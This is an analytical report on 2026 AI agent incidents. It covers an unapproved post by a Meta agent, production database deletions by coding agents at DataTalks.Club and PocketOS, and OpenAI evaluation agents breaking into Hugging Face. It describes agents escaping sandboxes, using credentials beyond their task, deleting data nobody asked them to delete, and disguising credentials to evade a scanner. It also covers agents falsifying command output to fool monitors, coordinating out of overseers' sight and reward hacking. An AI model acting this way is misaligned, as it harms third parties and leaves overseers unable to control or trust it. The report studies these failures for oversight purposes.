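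It is also unclear how much harm the exposure did. If employees read the data without authorisation, users lost privacy even if the data never left the company; otherwise, this was a near miss with a high severity rating. The statement that "no user data was mishandled" suggests that nothing worse happened, but it doesn't rule out that someone looked. The OECD's monitor nevertheless treats the harm as realised. Its AI-generated entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although The Information described an in-house tool *similar* to OpenClaw, which is a separate agent program. The AI Incident Database (2026) is more careful about blame and labels its claims as alleged, but it dates the incident to 18 March. That appears to be the date of the news coverage, as the articles place the event in the week before.

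### Who is responsible when a person follows the advice?

The agent posted without approval and so changed a system without permission, which makes the post an agent incident, though a trivial one by itself. The data exposure came from a person following an AI system's advice, so it required both the agent's wrong answer and the employee's action. Headlines that attribute the whole event to a "rogue agent" merge the post and the exposure, while Meta's emphasis on technical changes leaves out the agent's part in starting the event.

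The employee at Meta could have tested the agent's advice, asked a colleague or noticed the label before acting. When Kiro deleted an environment, there may have been no such chance to prevent the damage. The case for blaming the agent is therefore weaker at Meta than in the Kiro outage, even though the agent at Meta took a step that nobody had approved and the engineers at Amazon had allowed Kiro to make changes.

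Requiring approval might not have helped much. The engineer had asked the agent for an analysis, perhaps because he did not know the answer himself. If the agent had shown him its answer first, he might well have read a fluent explanation and posted it under his own name. The error in the answer would have caused the same exposure, but the news story would have been about a colleague's bad advice instead of an agent's unauthorised post.

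Limits on the agent's permissions would not have prevented the exposure either, because the employee's permissions allowed it. Nik Kairinos, the head of RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had not needed privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". His company sells AI safety software, so he has an interest in the problem, but he describes the mechanism correctly. Requiring a second approval to open sensitive data to a large group of employees would be more useful, because that rule works whether the idea came from an agent, a wiki or a colleague.

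AI's role is also harder to detect when a person acts on its advice. At Meta, the system logs would show an employee changing data access, and investigators could connect this to an agent only because the advice was in a labelled forum post. If the employee had asked a chatbot privately and typed in what it suggested, the logs would look like those of any other human mistake. Amazon could link one of its March outages to an outdated wiki page only because somebody had traced the engineer's decision back to the AI tool. Companies that do not ask where the advice came from will record such incidents as user error, so there are probably more cases than are known.

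## DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, early 2026: two small companies lose their production data

Amazon and Meta kept their logs and internal reviews private, so outsiders had to work out what the AI tools had done from incomplete information. Small companies sometimes publish more. In early 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and each company's founder wrote a long account naming the command responsible. Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club blamed himself, while Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed his suppliers. Both companies got their data back, although several published records still describe it as lost.

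### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

DataTalks.Club is an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of a newer project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

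Both projects relied on Terraform, which uses a state file to record everything it has built. Its "plan" command compares the engineer's description of the system with the state file and lists the changes needed, and "apply" makes those changes. "Destroy" removes everything listed in the state file. The same command can therefore be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in the folder.

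Grigorev had put the new site into the same Terraform project as the course platform so that they could share a private network. This saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had recommended a separate project, and he overruled it.

He had also recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, although he thought he kept it in online storage. Without it, Terraform treated the whole system as unbuilt and planned to create all of it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled expecting five or six new items and seeing about a hundred. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it began creating them while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but it had already made some duplicates.

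Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old records with the new items. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the new state file with the one that described the course platform, and he did not notice.

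Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed running "destroy" instead. It argued that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. The advice was sound for the state file that had been in the folder earlier, but the old file had since replaced it, so the command deleted the course platform's database, servers and network. Grigorev found out when the site stopped loading.

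The file was older than the one it replaced, but it described the live system accurately. That is why the command deleted so much, and why a check for errors in the file would have found none. Grigorev needed to see the list of what the command was about to delete. Terraform normally prints that list and waits for a person to type "yes", but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

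### How the courses came back

At first Grigorev was calm. AWS saved a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., so he expected to lose less than a day of data. Then he found that AWS had deleted the snapshots along with the database, which he had not known it would do. A log still listed the latest snapshot, but he could not open it.

He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his AWS bill and received a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see and took about 24 hours to restore it to his account. He rebuilt the database and checked it. The table of students' answers held 1,943,200 rows, and all the homework was visible.

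He writes that without that hidden copy, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost. He had not arranged for AWS to keep the copy and did not know it existed. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), another AI-generated entry, states that he "lost 2.5 years of data", although he had recovered it more than a week before the entry's date.

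### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev started adding safeguards while he waited for AWS. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, which blocks deletion of the database until somebody switches the protection off. He moved the state file to online storage so that he would still have it when he changed laptops. He also stopped the agent from running Terraform commands. It could still generate a plan, but he would review it and run the commands himself.

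He assumed that a deletion might still happen, so he added backups that do not depend on the database or on Terraform. Every night, an automatic job also builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to confirm that it works, and then switches it off, keeping it as a spare. Before the incident, he had never tested a full restore.

By the time of the interview, Grigorev had moved the new site into its own Terraform project. He still kept everything in one AWS account, because separate accounts for development and production seemed too much work for one person. He said that for anything serious an agent should have no way to reach production, but that he accepts the risk in his own case. He did not say whether he still runs every Terraform command himself.

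He has little faith in lists of forbidden commands. He recalled a social media post about OpenAI's Codex, which was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but the reasoning is sound, because a list can miss some ways of deleting a file, while removing an account's deletion rights blocks them all.

### Was it Grigorev's fault?

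"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes, and his readers largely agreed. He had let the agent both plan and apply the Terraform changes. In a Hacker News thread about *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, one commenter pointed out that Terraform separates the two steps so that somebody can check the plan in between.

He also told Rootly that he does not blame Claude. Working by hand, he said, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run "destroy", because he knows what that does. This is an odd defence of the agent, because it means the agent made a mistake he would have avoided. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so that step was in its session record when it proposed the command. Grigorev had missed that step when he judged the proposal.

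The agent ran a reasonable command on the wrong thing, so Wang and colleagues label the cause "wrong target". When they recreated the situation with an old state file, none of 12 sessions with models from two newer setups ended in a deletion. The models they tested may have been more careful, or something in Grigorev's long session, which he did not publish in full, may have made the mistake more likely.

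### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane published his account on X the next day, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

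According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, roughly meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume was at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, so the agent needed a Railway token. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.

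Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface that lets other programs control Railway's services. The request needed no confirmation. Within nine seconds, the production volume and the backups that Railway kept with it were gone.

It is still unclear why an agent working on staging deleted a production volume. Asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. An explanation the agent wrote after the fact is weak evidence of what happened. PocketOS may have attached one volume to both environments, or the agent may have picked up the wrong volume's identifier. If the environments shared the volume, restricting the agent's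 token to staging might not have prevented the deletion.

In the confession, which Crane treats as his best evidence that the agent broke its safety rules, the agent quotes a rule against destructive *git* commands. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule does not cover deleting a storage volume at a hosting company. The agent also quotes an instruction never to guess, which is too vague to enforce. Crane quotes no rule against deleting volumes, so this case differs from the Replit deletion, where the user had declared a freeze.

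### The date and the 30 hours

The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane mentions a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The length of the outage is harder to establish. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both report a 30-hour outage. The number probably comes from Crane, who wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had loaded a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their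 records. The service was therefore completely down for less than 30 hours, but the recent data was missing for about two days.

Because of those gaps, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

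### What Railway recovered

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported the loss of months of data. That fairly reflected what Crane knew when he wrote his post, but it was soon out of date. On Sunday evening Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in and restored the data within an hour, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post dated 27 April.

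The sources disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full". The Deep Dive says a three-month gap remains.

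Full recovery seems more likely. The gap The Deep Dive describes runs from PocketOS's old backup to the deletion. Crane was missing the same data on Saturday, before Railway intervened, so the site probably took that detail from his first post. Still, Railway has a commercial interest in saying that everything was recovered, and neither company has published a count like Grigorev's 1,943,200 rows.

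The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps them whether or not a customer has set up backups. As at AWS, the data was recovered from a copy that the customer could not see.

The backups that customers can see offered less protection. Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, with copies kept for up to 89 days. These help if a faulty update damages the data. But Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so customers could not rely on them if the volume itself was deleted. Abdelwahab describes this slightly differently, saying that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, but he does not explain whether they still existed.

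### How the four companies share responsibility

**Railway** has given the most detailed response. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has now added the same delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. He acknowledges that Railway's process for creating tokens made it too easy to choose one with more access than the work required, and promises to review the process.

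Abdelwahab disputes Crane's description of the tokens. Crane wrote that customers could not restrict a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning its holder could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, including one for a single project that customers can restrict to one environment. Crane's token was the broadest kind and covered his whole account.

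Abdelwahab seems to be right about environments, but Crane's complaint about operations still stands. Railway's narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but apart from a login system for outside apps, Abdelwahab describes nothing that limits what the holder can do there, for example by allowing it to change web addresses but not delete disks. Even a token limited to PocketOS's production project would probably have been able to delete the production volume.

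Crane also criticised Railway for promoting a new service that connects agents to its platform and, he said, used the same permissions. The agent did not use that service, so the incident is not evidence against it. Abdelwahab says the service issues short-lived tokens and offers agents a fixed set of tools, and concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do but does not stop it from using a permitted tool on the wrong target.

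**Cursor** decided how its agent asked for approval and which files and commands it could use. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy production environments. He does not explain how he had configured them, so it is hard to tell whether a guardrail failed or was never switched on. He also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes. The admission is relevant to Cursor's record, but Crane does not show that the same bug contributed to this incident. Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive both reported that Cursor had made no statement, and it seems not to have made one since.

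**Anthropic** trained the model that looked for a token and deleted a disk instead of reporting the mismatch and stopping. The company does not appear to have made a statement either. Crane stresses that he was paying for its flagship model, so nobody could tell him to use a better one. He left the model's responsibility for a later post. A more cautious model would make such deletions rarer, but PocketOS could not have relied on that alone to protect its only recent copy of the data.

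PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and had no backup outside Railway from the previous three months. Crane says he did not know what the token could do, and Railway agrees that this was not obvious. But even a token that only managed web addresses could have taken his customers' sites offline, which was reason enough to keep it away from an agent working on staging. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers and was documenting everything, and later that he wanted to work with Railway on its tools. He does not seem to have published any changes to PocketOS's own practices.

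### Confirmation or delay

Crane wants every destructive request to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One objection is that APIs are meant for programs to use without a person present. A company's automatic systems may delete hundreds of temporary disks a day, and if each deletion sent a message to somebody's phone, people would soon approve the requests without reading them. If the API only required a second request, an agent could send that too.

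Railway's delay avoids this problem, because ordinary deletions go through without interruption and users can undo mistakes if they notice them within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a delay would have been enough for him. A company that mistakenly deletes an archive it opens once a month might not notice in time.

The delay also does not cover every kind of loss. In May 2026 a Railway customer replaced a database volume by mistake and asked for help in the forum thread *Production Data Loss*. The reply said that deleted volumes have a 48-hour grace period, but indicated that a volume wiped without being deleted, as the customer's was, does not. Customers still need a copy stored elsewhere to recover from that kind of mistake. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now describes continuous archiving to a separate storage location and advises customers to practise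 a restore before they need one.

### Which control would have stopped each deletion?

| Control | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no credentials that can delete production | Stops the deletion | Stops the deletion |
| Deletion protection or a delay | Saves the database, but not the servers | Makes the deletion reversible |
| A person approves each destructive command | Stops it only if he reads the list of what will go | Probably stops it, since nobody had asked for a deletion |
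| Recent backup stored elsewhere | Does not stop it, but shortens the recovery | Does not stop it, but shortens the recovery |

Restricting credentials is the only control in the table that would have prevented both deletions without relying on somebody's attention. It was the least convenient control for Grigorev, who wanted the agent to manage the infrastructure and would have had to set up separate permissions for production. At PocketOS it would have caused almost no inconvenience, because the staging task did not require a token for managing web addresses.

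The DataTalks.Club incident makes human approval look like a weaker safeguard. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, saw the agent's proposal to run "destroy" and thought it made sense. He relied on the agent's explanation, which sounded right, but the list of items to be deleted would have shown him his production database. An approval request is therefore much more useful if it names the actual database or disk.

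### A confession and a complaint

Grigorev's post is the better guide for someone running a small system. He includes decisions that make him look careless, such as ignoring the agent's advice in order to save a few dollars, which readers could make differently. He also describes his repairs in enough detail for others to copy. Crane's account starts when the agent encounters the mismatch. He says little about why the token was in that file, what the agent could do without approval, or why his own backup was three months old, although a similar company could fix all of these problems without waiting for a supplier.

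But when customers take the blame, suppliers can face less pressure to change. Grigorev was surprised that AWS deleted his backups with the database, and told Rootly that he did not know who had thought this was a good idea. In his postmortem, he treats it as something he should have checked, and he makes no requests of AWS or Anthropic. Neither company is known to have changed anything as a result. Crane, by contrast, complained about defaults that affected every Railway customer, and Railway changed its API within days.

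Crane also wrote in the middle of the crisis, before he knew whether the data had survived. News sites and incident databases copied his account, and some never added that the data was recovered. Grigorev waited about a week and could report the outcome. Ideally, a company would publish a quick warning and then a full postmortem, but one that has called in lawyers has good reason not to write the postmortem.

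Railway's own account is also incomplete. Its title emphasizes AI agents, but the same API call had already deleted another customer's production database on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), that customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one, without mentioning an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the call performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". If Railway had added the 48-hour delay after that loss, Crane could have undone the agent's deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

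## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: a lab's own report and outside reviews

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. The agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, by contrast, damaged the companies that were using them. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of the break-in, so readers can compare them, which was impossible for the failures inside Amazon and Meta. OpenAI had also recently dealt with a smaller, similar incident, so there is some evidence of how widely it applied what it had learned.

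### An agent posts to GitHub against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the agent found a better training method while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got past the block on outside access and posted to GitHub.

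Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and several later records credit it. The conflicting instructions partly explain why the agent tried to post there, but they don't excuse breaking out of the sandbox to do so.

In another case, an agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the agent disguised a login credential so the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps can produce a result nobody would approve.

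OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions through long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it for the user to check. Then it restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no count. It rated all the missed actions low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. This was a near miss, and the low rating seems partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

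OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. On the day it published this, its staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may still have been accurate, since it concerned employees' use of the model and the agents at Hugging Face came from evaluations. In its later technical report, OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring on internal coding work and monitored research less closely. The company had fixed the problem where it first noticed it, but not in its evaluations.

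### The breach and its discovery

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests to measure a model's full ability, and relies on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The two models involved in the breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, and an unreleased research model trained for persistence, which did most of the damage. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service they had permission to use, then entered Hugging Face with the help of credentials left exposed online.

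The trouble had started about two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which becomes an improvised message board |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this and some use of the board |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
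| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out the service, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
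| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its agents to the attack, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised that the intruder was an autonomous agent, but did not know which model was running it. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

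OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies identified the attacker by comparing their evidence.

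The agents caused actual harm to Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private evaluation data, and some rows from a private dataset ended up in a public one.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, nonetheless said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it worked out what it could do.

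### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's account is milder, acknowledging that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The table supports the blunter version. On 27 June, responders saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance. So some people at OpenAI knew about it, but the information did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

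In its July repair, OpenAI treated the break-in as an ordinary security flaw. It rebuilt the service, removed a shared login, blocked the vulnerable route and reported the flaw to the software's developer. These steps were sensible, but they didn't address why agents kept attacking the service. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

Waiting also did harm because the research model was still in training while the message board and the internet access were available. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI found that some of those rewards had gone to cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI later searched its training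 records, it found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

A blameless postmortem would also explain why letting the test continue seemed reasonable on 27 June. OpenAI does not explain the decision, though alarms may have seemed normal for a test of hacking ability. It describes its report as technical and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the report has the least detail about the decisions people made.

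### What the outside reviewers found

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that models write before acting, and a copy of the main message board. The team found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

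OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90 percent took part in it, some perhaps only briefly. The board may have led them to join the attack, but agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a typical sample. Researchers later rebuilt the board for a controlled test.

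Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. In an ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data that proves it has broken into the target. It has to get in through one specified flaw, and in some tasks that flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks, no model has ever produced a correct answer, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198.

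The agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, in under four hours according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running that check.

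The agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. One agent, whose name for itself began with PHASEONE, sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents worked on replacing the target software with an easier version, and others on altering transcripts or interfering with the scoring. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that might ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information.

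This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs stored there that might show how the scorer worked. METR therefore concludes that the agents seem to have been motivated more by understanding the scorer than by stealing answers. The transcripts also show that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment.

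Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process shut them down. Much of the activity had therefore ended before Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the reviewers agree on the main events. Both attribute most of the activity to the research model, describe agents coordinating on an improvised board, and treat impossible tasks as an important cause. Both also found that agents trying to hide what they were doing mostly meant to fool automatic graders rather than people.

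OpenAI and METR differ on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". That explains part of what happened, since agents did search for material related to their tasks and download private evaluation files, but it leaves out that they could already calculate the flags. Elsewhere, OpenAI mentions that models tried to stop the evaluator from noticing how they had obtained an answer, which fits METR's reading. The two explanations lead to different precautions. Moving the answers somewhere safer would help against theft, but it would not have stopped agents that already had the flags and were worried about a scorer.

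The accounts also seem to conflict about the logs. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which a command appeared to return output that it had not produced. All the examples were small, obvious tests, and METR found no agent that had managed to erase its past actions. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that nobody changed a record after it was stored, while METR counts false output that the system recorded accurately. A monitor reading such a record would still be wrong about what the agent had done.

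In under a week, these agents found a working way to falsify parts of their own record, which makes transcripts somewhat weaker evidence than METR's earlier list of incidents suggested.

A smaller discrepancy concerns how many tasks are impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited as intended, but the tasks that no model has solved make up only 22 percent. If OpenAI did not check how agents obtained their flags, some of the "correct" answers may have come from another flaw or from cheating, and OpenAI's 22 percent figure would then underestimate the share of impossible tasks.

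Each author also had information that the others lacked. Hugging Face knew what happened on its own machines. Only OpenAI described the warnings in May and June, the rewards for cheating during training, and a further break-in on 19 July in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The outside team did not study these events or see OpenAI's report before publication, so no independent party has confirmed OpenAI's account of them.

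OpenAI revised its public account as it learned more. It added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services, and said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. The technical report, however, attributes part of the 19 July break-in to a separate model from the same family as Astra. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, argues that such revisions are a sign of healthy reporting as long as the company dates them.

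### How independent was the review?

OpenAI chose the dates that METR's team could investigate, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. In return, METR could state whether the removals mattered. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

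METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, but that they stand by the report's substance.

The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The analysis agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. One analysis agent reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled it, although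 it saw no specific case of lying.

OpenAI was more cooperative than these terms suggest. The team at first had two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, which led to substantial revisions. METR traced a sample of board messages to the transcripts and estimates that its set covers the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Its numbers are therefore reasonably good for the week it studied, although OpenAI chose that week.

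### METR's proposal for investigations

On 28 July, before its researchers arrived at OpenAI, METR called for AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also called for in-depth investigations of the most serious cases, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers.

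Such an investigation would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. It would then look for the root cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it. METR accepts that a full answer could take weeks or months and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower inquiry.

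Its work at OpenAI was closer to that narrower inquiry.

| Access METR asks for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
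| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that leave out parts of the training data | None |

Outsiders would need the missing items to identify a root cause. OpenAI's explanation, based on its training records, is plausible, but outsiders cannot test whether rewards for cheating produced the behaviour or whether the planned changes to training will remove it.

Giving outsiders more access is difficult. Training methods are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and OpenAI cited intellectual property for several of its redactions. It had also blocked access to the research model, even for its own researchers. This was a cautious response to the model's attack on another company, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the model to see what set off the behaviour. A compromise would be to let investigators study the model on isolated machines, though this would take time and leave some risk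 of another escape.

No company appears to have published a detailed reply to METR's proposal. In its plan of action, OpenAI assigns internal responsibility for future incidents but does not promise to bring in outside investigators. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could start work sooner after an incident, but how useful they were would still depend on what they could see and publish.

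### Did the lessons hold?

OpenAI made its largest changes in the areas that had failed. It extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June test. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI already knew the details of the breach when it made this claim, and METR did not have the chance to check it.

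OpenAI also halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, two days after the technical report came out.

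About three weeks later, on 20 September, another agent got past a network restriction during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a broader pause, covering the rest of the training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to a series of other incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

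On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

These events suggest that OpenAI improved its response more than its containment. An agent could still get around a network restriction after a summer of work on that problem, which is a poor result. But in June OpenAI let a run continue after tracing suspicious activity to it, while in September it stopped the run and then much else, at considerable cost. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had found a weakness.

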